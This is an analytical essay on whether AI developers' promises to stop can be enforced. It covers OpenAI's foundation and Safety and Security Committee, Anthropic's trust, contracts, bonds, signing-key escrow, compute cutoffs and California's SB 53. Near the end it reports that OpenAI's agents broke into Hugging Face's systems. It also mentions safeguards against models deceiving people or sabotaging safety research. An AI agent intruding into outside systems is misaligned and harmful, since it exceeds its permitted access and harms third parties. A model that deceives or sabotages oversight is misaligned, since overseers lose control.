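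The rule also leaves room to argue about which decisions concern safety. In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), some of the advocates who had opposed the original plan regret that the rule doesn't explicitly cover other decisions in which profit and the mission may conflict, such as lobbying. Lobbying against a safety law could do as much harm as releasing a model.

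The foundation can most directly order a stop through its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can require the company to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if a model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Without the SSC, management would have the last word on most releases. An internal group assesses each model, but Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release (Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

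The SSC's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. When a reporter asked him in November 2025 whether the committee had ever held back a release, he declined to say, citing confidentiality. Outsiders therefore can't tell how willing the committee is to overrule management.

The SSC also needs enough staff to form its own view. Under the memorandum, the company must give the foundation reasonable access to its research, models and employees without charge, and the foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. The SSC could use this access to borrow engineers to test a model, but those engineers might hesitate to recommend halting a release that their colleagues had spent months preparing. Not For Private Gain sensibly recommended that the SSC have full-time staff and outside experts, because part-time directors can't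 supervise thousands of employees alone.

### What the attorneys general can do

The foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it consents to any of the following:

- a change of control of the company
- a change to the company's mission
- a material reduction in the foundation's special rights
- a move of either headquarters out of California

The attorney general could use those 21 days to ask a court to block the change. Disputes over the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The list includes moving the head office but not training or releasing a dangerous model, so the attorney general might not be told of such a model in advance. Regular meetings with OpenAI's directors and executives may reveal some of these plans. OpenAI must also pay for experts to help the attorney general, but only to review changes on the list.

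*Not For Private Gain* argues that the attorneys general could step in if the SSC allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. That follows from their power over charities, but they would have to show that the reasons were commercial, and directors who wanted to release the model would probably have written down a safety argument for it.

California's attorney general may not want OpenAI to close. The preamble to the attorney general's memorandum with OpenAI credits the company with thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year for the state's economy, and OpenAI agreed to keep its headquarters in California. The two sides can end the memorandum by written consent, so a future attorney general could agree to release OpenAI from all its terms.

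### Could the foundation halt training or close the company?

If the danger comes from what a model does inside the company, the SSC would need to stop the model's training or internal use, not just its release.

The memorandum doesn't clearly give the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) the power to stop a training run. The phrase "up to and including halting the release" suggests that the most the committee can demand is that the company withhold a model. But another paragraph gives the SSC oversight of safety practices in "model development and deployment", with an "effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area. If the committee can refuse to approve an unsafe way of developing a model, it can arguably stop a training run that relies on that method. The company could reply that the paragraph covers general processes, not individual runs.

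OpenAI defined the Safety and Security Committee's authority more fully in a September 2024 board resolution, which it had not published when *Not For Private Gain* was written. The better reading is probably that the committee can block training it considers unsafe, because oversight of development would mean little otherwise. But this power is a poor basis for a stop commitment, because it depends on a disputed reading of a private document.

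The foundation could also halt training by appointing company directors who would order a halt and removing those who would not. But most members of the foundation's board also sit on the company's board, so they would largely be removing themselves. Kolter was the only exception when the structure took effect. In September 2026 the foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. He and Kolter can press the foundation's other board members to stop training, but can't outvote them.

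OpenAI's shareholders can resist a halt, but only slowly. They can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. In October 2025 the foundation owned 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%, which left 47% for everyone else. If every share carries one vote, the other shareholders would need either Microsoft or the foundation to reach two-thirds. Even then, the foundation would appoint the replacements. A determined foundation could therefore keep a halt in place for a long time if only shareholders opposed it.

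Dissolving the company is harder because shareholders must also approve it. The SSC cannot dissolve the company. The foundation can choose the board, but with 26% of the stock it would need almost a third of the remaining shares to reach a majority. In October 2025, Microsoft's stake would have been just enough, but Microsoft would have had to vote to destroy an investment worth about $135 billion. New stock has since changed these percentages.

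Besides its shares, the foundation holds a warrant that would give it more stock if OpenAI's share price rose at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the foundation a reason to favor speed over caution. The temptation is harder to resist because a charity can do a great deal of good with the money, so even unselfish directors could feel it.

### Is the stop-and-assist clause binding?

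Under the memorandum, the company "will publish" OpenAI's Charter, which contains the promise to stop competing with a careful rival and start helping it. The memorandum describes the Charter as setting out "the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission".

Not For Private Gain reads this as a requirement to adopt the Charter, and therefore as a renewed commitment to stop and assist. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office gave that reading some support by calling the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". But the advocates acknowledge that the clause would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it isn't.

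An attorney general could still try to enforce the Charter's clause on assisting a competitor. California agreed not to oppose the restructuring partly because OpenAI said it would use the Charter's principles. If OpenAI then ignored one of them, the state could argue that OpenAI had broken the agreement. OpenAI would answer that it promised to publish the Charter and did so, and that the clause leaves the details to be worked out case by case. OpenAI's answer is stronger, because a court would be reluctant to order one of the world's most valuable companies to assist a competitor on the basis of a promise to publish a document.

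The clause is best understood as a published statement of principle that creates no independent legal duty for the company. It is still some evidence of what the mission means. If a careful rival were close to building AGI, directors who wanted to stop could cite the clause to help show that stopping was consistent with the mission, and directors who refused even to consider stopping would be harder to defend. The rival is not a party to the memorandum and probably could not enforce the clause. Taking the Charter off the website would be a clear breach, but Altman's decision to leave the clause out of his 2026 principles probably was not.

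### What happened in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board once had more power than the foundation has now, because it controlled the business directly. On November 17, 2023, it used that power to fire Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him soon left the board.

The directors had acted within their authority and no court overruled them, but they lost because staff and investors refused to accept the decision. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). Microsoft had offered to hire them, and many of them were about to sell stock in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

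After the board fired Altman, executives warned it that the company would collapse without him and that a collapse would betray the company's mission. Helen Toner, one of the directors, replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist at the time of the firing and had also voted for it as a director, confirmed the exchange when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit in October 2025.

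Toner was right that the mission doesn't require OpenAI to survive, but letting the company collapse would not have ended its work. Microsoft had a license to much of OpenAI's technology, and if it had also hired the staff, it could have continued the work under its own name, with no charity in control.

Sutskever testified that the directors also discussed, that weekend, a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. He said that he opposed the idea, that the other directors were more supportive, and that practical obstacles soon ended the talks. This is the closest OpenAI is known to have come to handing its work to a rival. However, the directors were trying to resolve a leadership crisis and had not concluded that Anthropic was about to build AGI.

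The episode is imperfect evidence about a safety stop. Fortune reports that safety concerns contributed to the firing, but an independent review found that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety. The directors also gave staff very little explanation. Employees who would not accept the unexplained dismissal of a popular chief executive might accept a halt backed by alarming test results, especially since so many of them signed the 2026 letter asking for the ability to slow down.

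The SSC can also halt a release without firing anyone, so it has a better chance of being obeyed than the 2023 board had. A long halt to training would be harder to enforce, because employees' stock is now worth far more than it was in 2023 and rivals would again be eager to hire them. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology once excluded AGI, but according to Not For Private Gain, that exclusion ended with the restructuring. Microsoft might therefore be able to sell AGI that OpenAI had built, even if OpenAI decided that nobody should.

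### How Anthropic divides control

Anthropic created its trust to give power over the board to people with no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the share prospectus filed on October 26, the trustees are meant to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trust holds one share of Class T stock, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors, currently four of seven. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) reports that one of those four seats needs an additional approval.

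The company's seven co-founders hold a single Class F share through a limited liability company. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors, and selling more stock doesn't dilute that percentage. Public investors share the remaining 49.9%. Amazon and Google, which owned 14.6% and 13.4% of the company after it went public, hold stock that normally has no vote.

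Employees other than the founders receive Class E stock, which has no economic rights and carries votes only on certain matters. It may still be important in a dispute with the trust.

The founders can use their share only if most of them agree. Otherwise, its votes follow those of the public shareholders, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have been at the company for a period of 90 days. The trust's share has no end date.

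The trustees can't order a pause themselves. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. They influence the company mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. Shortly before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust could also block important decisions, under terms Anthropic had not disclosed. In 2023, Morley and colleagues described only a right to advance notice of some major board actions. Neither source shows that the trust can veto a particular model.

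The trust has a majority on the board only when all four of its seats are filled. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous author loops (2026), reports that one of the four was vacant on October 7, 2026, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties, so Dario Amodei would have decided the matter if the trust's three directors had voted to pause training and the other three had voted against.

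### Who can overrule the trust?

When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. It explained that the design was experimental and might need correcting. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the company went public, objected that outsiders could not judge the trust's strength because Anthropic had not published the details. If a small group of investors could assemble the votes, the trustees would have power only while those investors approved of their decisions.

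loops found no way in the October charter for shareholders to override the trust. Converting its share into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent. The author inferred that any override must be in the trust agreement, which was private.

Anthropic's stock offering changed who is most able to overrule its trust. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders can do so if the employees join them. An override by Amazon, Google or the public is therefore much less of a worry than the 2024-era criticism suggested, but the people who run the company and build its models now hold that power. OpenAI's staff defeated its board in 2023 by threatening to leave, whereas Anthropic's staff could help defeat the trust through a formal vote.

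Founders and employees who care about safety might use the override well, to resist trustees who had become careless or had given in to a government. But they also own a lot of stock. Each founder had about 240 million ordinary shares at the time of the filing, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. A founder who kept the pledge to give away 80% would still have about $4 billion. The trustees own no stock, which is meant to make them more impartial, but the override puts people with a financial stake above them.

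Anthropic has also planned for the trust losing its share. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, quotes the company's aim to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The company's public benefit purpose would still bind its directors if the new holder did not support Anthropic's mission. Flexibility is useful while the structure is untested, but a company must give it up to make a credible commitment.

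### Who would have to agree to stop Anthropic?

Suppose in 2027 the trustees conclude that Anthropic's next model is too dangerous to train, and Amodei disagrees. The trustees can first ask the board to order a pause. If all four of the trust's directors agree, they can outvote the other three, and they can replace Amodei if he refuses. If the directors won't act, the trustees can elect new ones. Even then, the pause would last only if enough of the staff accepted it, because the founders could ask employees to help them overrule the trust, or could leave and start again elsewhere.

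The board could stop the company's research and close its products on its own, but a full wind-down would need stockholders' approval. Under Delaware's general rule, holders of a majority of the voting stock must approve a sale of nearly all the assets, and the founders' share would decide that vote.

The trust's directors could block dissolution on the board if they voted together, and the founders could block it in the shareholder vote, so it needs support from both groups. A majority of the founders and a willing board could carry out Amodei's November promise to stop, even if that meant dissolving the company, and the public shareholders could not vote it down.

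Once the founders' share disappeared, the trust would still choose most of the directors, and the founders would no longer have a controlling vote. That might make a pause easier. But ordinary shareholders would then decide whether to dissolve the company, and they would have little reason to vote for heavy losses. The board would also be divided into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms, which KSL notes can stop a hostile buyer from quickly replacing a whole board. A founder who wanted Anthropic to remain able to close itself would have to secure that ability before leaving.

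The table lists who would have to agree at each company, assuming that Delaware's general rules apply and the charter doesn't require more.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can withhold a release? | Management, the company's board or the SSC | Management or the board |
| Who can pause training? | Management or the board; the SSC arguably | Management or the board |
| Who can replace a board that won't pause? | The foundation, though most of its directors sit on both boards | The trust, for four of seven seats |
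| Who must approve a sale of nearly all the assets? | The board, the foundation and a majority of the voting stock | The board and, in effect, the founders |
| Who must approve dissolution? | The board and a majority of the voting stock | The board and, in effect, the founders |
| Who can weaken the supervising body? | The foundation can give up its own special stock, after notice to the attorney general | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |
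| Does a public official supervise that body? | Yes, as a charity | No comparable agreement with an attorney general |

### Which company has the stronger check?

OpenAI has the better rule for halting a release. A named committee can order a halt regardless of the company's own thresholds, and the directors are not allowed to consider profit when safety is at stake. Anthropic's prospectus has no obvious equivalent. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on such decisions.

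Anthropic's trustees are better placed than OpenAI's nonprofit directors to use their power impartially, because they can't profit from the company's stock and don't sit on its board. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit-law scholar, considers OpenAI's settlement stronger than its earlier proposals but says of its overlapping boards that "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Separate trustees like Anthropic's, with the power of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee to halt a release, would be a better check than either company has.

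Even disinterested trustees may be reluctant to order a stop. Existing trustees choose new ones for one-year terms, which can be renewed without limit. The trustees must give notice of appointments to a committee of Anthropic's board that includes Daniela Amodei, the company's president. Frazier called the dependence on a few appointees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

In October 2026 Anthropic's four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Their backgrounds seem to support that view, but they could hire experts to judge the technical evidence, and experience of making unpopular decisions may be at least as useful as expertise in AI safety.

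A different criticism is that bodies like these have too much power. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, it agreed that Ben & Jerry's would have an independent board that Unilever could not easily remove. After Ben & Jerry's decided in 2021 to stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory, several US states sold a total of almost $1 billion of pension holdings in Unilever. A critic told Fortune that the directors could do whatever they liked "no matter how much damage it would inflict on Unilever".

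Investors in an AI developer could reasonably fear something similar, because a mistaken closure could cost them hundreds of billions of dollars while the people who ordered it would lose almost nothing. But a body that had to avoid any serious loss to shareholders could never enforce a stop commitment. The second panel in the model clause is a better safeguard against mistakes, because it must confirm the danger before anyone can close the company.

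## Could contracts, bonds or escrow hold a developer to its promise?

OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust get their power from their companies' own founding documents, and insiders may be able to weaken both. A developer that wanted a firmer commitment could give outsiders a claim against it by signing a contract, depositing money it would lose if it broke its word, or handing over something it needs to train models.

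### When is a promise to stop a contract?

American and English courts generally enforce a promise only if the other side gave something for it, such as money, work or a promise in return, which lawyers call consideration. A pledge on a company's website usually lacks consideration, but a safety organization could provide it by buying stock or by testing the developer's models for free. American courts sometimes enforce a promise without consideration if someone predictably relied on it and would otherwise suffer an injustice, but they may limit the remedy. An engineer who turned down another job because of a stop commitment might recover some lost pay, but a judge would be unlikely to order the developer to halt a training run.

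The wording must also be definite enough for a judge to apply. A court would probably not enforce a promise to stop "if AI becomes too dangerous", but it would be much more likely to enforce a promise not to start a training run above a stated size once a named panel has certified a danger.

Only the parties to a contract and its beneficiaries can enforce it, as the law firm Cravath's *Post-Crispo World* (2024) explains. A contract made for the good of humanity probably wouldn't give members of the public the right to sue, so the developer should sign with named organizations that can afford lawyers. The legal scholar Geoffrey Manne has proposed a similar arrangement for charities, in which an outside "contract plaintiff" could monitor the managers and sue them.

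### Why courts reject large penalties

The parties might want to write an enormous penalty into the contract. American courts enforce an agreed sum only if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss from a breach. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) contrasts this with the more flexible English rule. Since 2015, English courts have asked whether the sum is out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest in performance. A safety organization could argue that its interest in preventing a catastrophe justifies a very large sum, but English courts have apparently never considered such a claim.

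Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter shows how strict the American rule can be. The agreement said that if Musk broke it, Twitter's damages could include the premium its shareholders would have lost. In *Luigi Crispo v. Elon R. Musk* (2023), the Delaware Court of Chancery reasoned that Twitter itself was never due to receive that premium, so a term letting the company claim it would be an unenforceable penalty. A safety organization that demanded $50 billion for a danger to the public would have the same problem, because most of the loss would fall on other people.

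Delaware's legislature soon made an exception for merger agreements, which made terms like Twitter's enforceable in August 2024, according to *Lost-Premium Damages in M&A*. For a company's promises to its shareholders under section 122(18), the Delaware General Assembly's synopsis mentions only the remedies "available under applicable contract law", so the rule against penalties probably still applies to those promises.

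### When would a judge order a developer to stop?

A judge can also order the developer to keep its promise, but courts usually do this only when money would be an inadequate remedy. A safety organization would have a good argument that it is inadequate, because the organization might lose no money from a dangerous training run and so could recover almost nothing in damages.

Judges are also more willing to forbid an act than to supervise months of work. In *Lumley v Wagner* (1852), an opera singer had agreed to perform only at one London theater and then signed with a rival. The court would not make her sing, but it barred her from singing elsewhere. A judge could similarly forbid a training run but would hesitate to make a developer's researchers help a competitor. If OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause were part of a contract, the promise to stop would therefore be easier to enforce than the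 promise to assist.

A contract is more useful for getting a court to order the developer to keep its promise than for getting money, so it should say that the other side may ask for such an order. *Merger Remedies Unbound* (2025) finds that Delaware courts treat these terms in merger agreements as presumptively enforceable. A developer that disobeyed the order would face fines for contempt of court, which a judge can increase every day. The rule against penalties limits what the parties can agree between themselves, but not how a judge punishes contempt.

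A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day or so. In federal court, an order made without hearing the other side lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can normally extend it once for the same period. A full trial takes longer, even when expedited. Twitter sued Musk in July 2022 and the judge set a trial for October, but Musk completed his purchase of the company before it took place. Courts can act fast enough to interrupt a training run that lasts several months, but a developer can publish a model's weights in minutes.

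The safety organization may also have to deposit security before it gets the order, to cover the developer's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. If a pause cost $100 million a day, security for a two-week pause could be $1.4 billion. The developer should agree in the contract to ask for only a token amount, though a judge could insist on more.

### The Windfall Clause

The most detailed legal work on an AI developer binding itself in advance concerns profits. In *The Windfall Clause* (2019), O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues proposed that developers promise early on to donate part of any extremely large profits. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of the world's economic output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1% of output, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that.

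In an example from O'Keefe and colleagues, a company earning $5 trillion in 2060 would owe about $488 billion a year. If the company had a 1% chance of earning that much, the promise would cost it about $650 million at signing, discounted for the long wait. They argue that directors could justify this to shareholders because American courts judge a decision by what was known at the time. They compare the promise to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was small, and that later brought him more than $5 billion.

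A young developer could justify a stop commitment in the same way. The argument is weaker for today's leading developers, which may be close to their triggers and would give up something valuable from the start.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, built a mathematical model of when companies would sign a promise to share their winnings. In the model, companies gained from signing in a wide range of scenarios and rarely wanted to leave, even after learning how capable their rivals were. But a company that signs can still try to win, unlike one that has promised to shut down.

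Enforcement is harder. In 2020, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike pointed out that a company making $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape the Windfall Clause for that year (*Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*). O'Keefe and colleagues conceded that the clause by itself probably couldn't deal with deliberate defiance.

*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English law, identifies three weaknesses:

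- A judge may dismiss a future windfall as "remote speculation" until shortly before it arrives. The analysis suggests leaving the question to experts chosen in advance, whose findings English courts rarely set aside, but warns that a developer would push for skeptics. A stop commitment could use a panel for the same reason.
- The clause promises money, so a judge may think damages are enough and refuse to order performance. A stop commitment is in a better position here.
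- The developer could sell its technology to a buyer acting in good faith, and the court would not make it break its contract with that buyer. A stop commitment has the same weakness.

The contract should forbid such sales explicitly. A general duty to act in good faith might not be enough, since *England & Wales & Windfalls* doubts that English courts would enforce one.

### A bond for a trillion-dollar company

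A bond is money that a third party holds and pays out if the developer breaks its promise. The bond deters a breach only if pL > G, where p is the chance of being caught and punished, L is the size of the bond and G is the gain from carrying on. The table applies this condition to a company worth $1 trillion, using invented but plausible costs.

| Promise | Gain from breaking it | Minimum bond if p is 90% | Minimum bond if p is 50% |
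| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause training for three months | $10 billion | $11 billion | $20 billion |
| Pause training for a year | $100 billion | $111 billion | $200 billion |
| Close permanently | $900 billion | $1 trillion | $1.8 trillion |

No company worth $1 trillion has $1 trillion to deposit, because most of its value lies in profits it has yet to earn. Even the $111 billion bond for a one-year pause would cost the developer almost $7 billion a year if the deposit earned 4% and investing the same money in chips would have earned 10%. A bank could guarantee the money instead, but US national banks generally may not commit more than 15% of their capital to one borrower, so even the largest could not guarantee $111 billion alone.

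The right size for the penalty also changes over time. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which discusses how a country could promise not to misuse powerful AI, warns that sums that look large today might seem trivial after AI has made the economy enormously bigger. A developer could avoid this problem by pledging stock. If it had to give up a quarter of its stock, it would lose $250 billion at today's value and $2.5 trillion if the company became ten times as valuable. With a 50% chance of punishment, that pledge would be enough to secure the one-year pause but far too small to secure closure.

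Directors can also come to see a bond as the price of breaking the promise. Those who would feel bound by a promise alone might be comfortable paying $11 billion to break it, particularly if a government offered to reimburse them.

Someone must also decide when to pay. An escrow agent, the third party holding the money, usually won't take sides in a dispute and may hand the money to a court. A standby letter of credit is faster because the bank pays when it receives a specified document, such as a panel's certificate, without investigating whether a breach occurred. The developer can sue afterward, arguing that the payment was a penalty, but it has already lost the use of the money.

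### How nuclear plants pay for their own closure

Money set aside in advance works better when it only has to pay for a closure, as it does in the nuclear industry. Since 1988 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has required the owners of nuclear power plants to show that they can pay to make each site safe after it closes. Most of the money is in trust funds outside the owners' control, though the NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report* notes that owners can also use guarantees from insurers or parent companies.

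The minimum depends on the type of reactor, and owners must adjust it every year for the costs of labor, energy and waste burial. They report to the NRC at least every two years, and every year once a reactor is within five years of closing. Owners must make up any shortfall in a report before the next one.

The funds have performed fairly well. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the NRC found apparent shortfalls at about a quarter of American reactors. By the end of 2024, the funds for the 94 operating reactors held about $84 billion, and the NRC found no shortfalls (Kock 2026, *Summary of Staff Biennial Review and Findings*). Another $11.5 billion was available for 23 closed reactors.

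An owner can pass the review before it has all the money. According to NRC figures, one reactor at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania had about $360 million against an estimated cost of $921 million. The NRC also counts the fund's growth over the many years that dismantling takes. An AI developer might have to close within weeks, so its fund would have to be full from the start.

A developer could afford to set aside money for its own shutdown. Six months' pay for 5,000 employees earning $500,000 a year would cost $1.25 billion, and the fund could also pay for guarding the model weights until they are deleted. Directors could then no longer object that closing would leave staff unpaid and models unguarded.

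But a decommissioning fund doesn't oblige anyone to close a plant or keep it closed. The Palisades nuclear plant in Michigan shut down in 2022, and Holtec bought it to dismantle it. As electricity became more valuable, Holtec decided to restart the plant instead, and in 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission allowed it to return to operating status. The fund gave nobody the right to insist that the plant stay shut.

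### Giving a trustee the keys

An independent trustee could make a breach physically harder by controlling something the developer needs. Software companies already use escrow, but for the opposite purpose of keeping software running. A supplier leaves its source code with an agent, who gives it to customers if the supplier goes out of business.

A developer needs its model weights every day, so a signing key is more practical to hand over to the trustee. A signing key is a secret number used to make digital signatures that others can check but can't forge. The developer could set up its chips to run large training jobs only with a recent signature from the trustee. If each signature lasted a week, the trustee could stop these jobs within seven days by not issuing a new one.

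The developer must not be able to switch off the check. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that let a user commit irrevocably to a set of rules for a fixed period and prove the commitment to others. The developer would have to install these chips before the trigger, and could still train models on any older chips it kept.

A trustee could also own the developer's trade secrets and other intellectual property, and license them back until the trigger. The developer could not then sell them to an innocent buyer, because it would not own them. The trustee could ask a court to stop anyone using them without a license, but would have to prove that a new model relied on them. The engineers could also use what they know to write new code and train another model, and the trustee's ownership would not deter a thief who had a copy of the old one.

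### Cutting off the chips

Most developers rent some of their computing power, so a supplier could agree to cut them off if a specified event occurs. In May 2026 SpaceX leased Anthropic a data center with about 220,000 Nvidia chips. Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that the company could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". It is unclear whether the contract contains this term (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*).

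A supplier is poorly placed to judge whether such a trigger has been met. One analyst expected SpaceX to make more than $2.5 billion a year in cash profit from the lease, which gives it a strong reason to leave the chips running. But SpaceX also develops AI that competes with Anthropic's, so it might turn them off too readily. An investor told Roytburg that the wording mattered less than "who's running the provision". The contract should therefore require the supplier to act when an independent panel certifies that the trigger has been met.

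The notice period matters too. Musk later described the deal as a 180-day lease that either side could then cancel with 90 days' notice, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. In 90 days, a developer could do a lot of training or move its work elsewhere. Anthropic also rents computing power from Amazon, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). Every supplier's contract would need the same clause, and no supplier could switch off a data center that the developer owned.

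### A combined design

These devices have different weaknesses, so a developer could combine them. Suppose that the trillion-dollar company agrees to the following terms, using the Safety Panel from the earlier model clause:

- Three nonprofits buy a little stock and sign a contract that forbids the company to train a more capable model once the panel certifies a danger. Any of them can sue, but all three must agree to release the company.
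- Large training runs need a trustee's signature, which lasts a week. The trustee may still sign for safety tests.
- Outside evaluators work inside the company and can see how it uses its chips.
- Every supplier of computing power must end forbidden training within two days of a notice from the evaluators. The company may not use a supplier that refuses this term.
- A group of banks guarantees $12 billion. They pay $1 billion to an unrelated charity for each week of forbidden training.

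The payments are weekly because a company that had already lost the whole bond would have no further reason to stop. Three months of extra training is worth $10 billion to the company, or about $0.8 billion a week. With a 90% chance of punishment, it expects to lose $0.9 billion a week, so the bond is just large enough to deter it.

Suppose the panel certifies a danger, and ten days later the company starts a forbidden run that it has described to the trustee as a safety test.

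| Day | Who acts | What happens | What the company can still do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Safety Panel | It certifies the danger, and the trustee stops signing for new models | Sell existing models and contest the certificate |
| 10 | The company | It starts the disguised run | Hide the run's real size |
| 13 | Evaluators | They see that the run is too large for a test and send out notices | Dispute their reading |
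| 14 | Nonprofits | They ask a court for an emergency order | Argue that the run is allowed |
| 15 | Suppliers and judge | Suppliers end the training, and the judge orders the company to stop | Use its own data centers, in contempt of court |
| 17 | Trustee | The last signature expires, and chips with the check stop | Use older chips without the check |
| 20 | Banks | They pay the first $1 billion if the run has continued | Sue to get the money back |

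An honest mistake should carry a lighter penalty. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes "safe harbor" rules that reduce penalties for a company that finds a violation through auditing, reports it promptly and corrects it. The contract could cancel the first payment if the company itself reported the run and stopped it immediately.

The timetable depends on someone noticing the run. Suppose the evaluators had a 70% chance of spotting it, a supplier 50%, and an employee willing to report it 40%. If these chances were independent, the chance that at least one would spot it would be 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 91%. They are not independent, because a company could avoid all three by training on its own older chips with a few loyal staff, and the bond would then be too small.

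The design also does little about a model that already exists. An executive could copy the weights before the panel met. If the contract gave them the right, the nonprofits could sue people who took trade secrets, but they couldn't stop engineers from resigning and using their general skills elsewhere.

A company could lawfully escape its promise by letting the bank guarantee and supply contracts expire before the trigger. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that participants renew their commitments some time before the old ones end, so that others have warning if one is preparing to leave. If each agreement lasted three years and the company had to renew it a year early, the nonprofits would have a year to find out why it had refused.

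## Can regulators and courts enforce a published promise to stop?

A contract lets a named organization enforce a developer's promise. A legislature can instead require the developer to keep any safety promises it publishes, and authorize a public official to enforce that requirement. California was the first to do this, with SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026.

### What SB 53 requires

The main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller developers of such models have lighter reporting duties, according to a California Assembly analysis.

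Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what protections it applies, and how it manages models it uses only internally. A catastrophe here means an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

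SB 53 requires a developer to "comply with" its own framework, which turns a voluntary policy into a legal duty. If the framework says the developer won't train a model past some threshold without certain protections, doing so breaks the law. But SB 53 doesn't require a framework to contain a promise to stop. A developer could describe its thresholds and protections, leave out what it would do if the protections failed, and probably still satisfy the law.

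SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer is following its framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek penalties, which can't exceed $1 million per violation. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million before they passed the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis. In the earlier example of a trillion-dollar company, skipping a three-month pause was worth $10 billion. With an even chance of punishment, the penalties would deter the company from skipping the pause only if a court found more than 20,000 violations.

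Employees may be a bigger threat to a developer than the penalty. They can see whether it follows its framework, and Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that whistleblowers can sue if their employer retaliates.

### The first allegations against OpenAI

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as "high" under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project said this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

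*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one couldn't. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model. It also conceded that it had no definitive test of whether a model could work independently for that long and relied on substitutes.

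A company that clarifies a rule on the day it releases the model in question comes very close to amending the rule. Still, a judge might hesitate to punish OpenAI for adopting a reading that its own text arguably allowed. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, and no penalty under SB 53 is publicly known.

A much larger case came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. California opened an investigation in August and served a subpoena on September 29 (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 16 the state sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The first page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB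 53.

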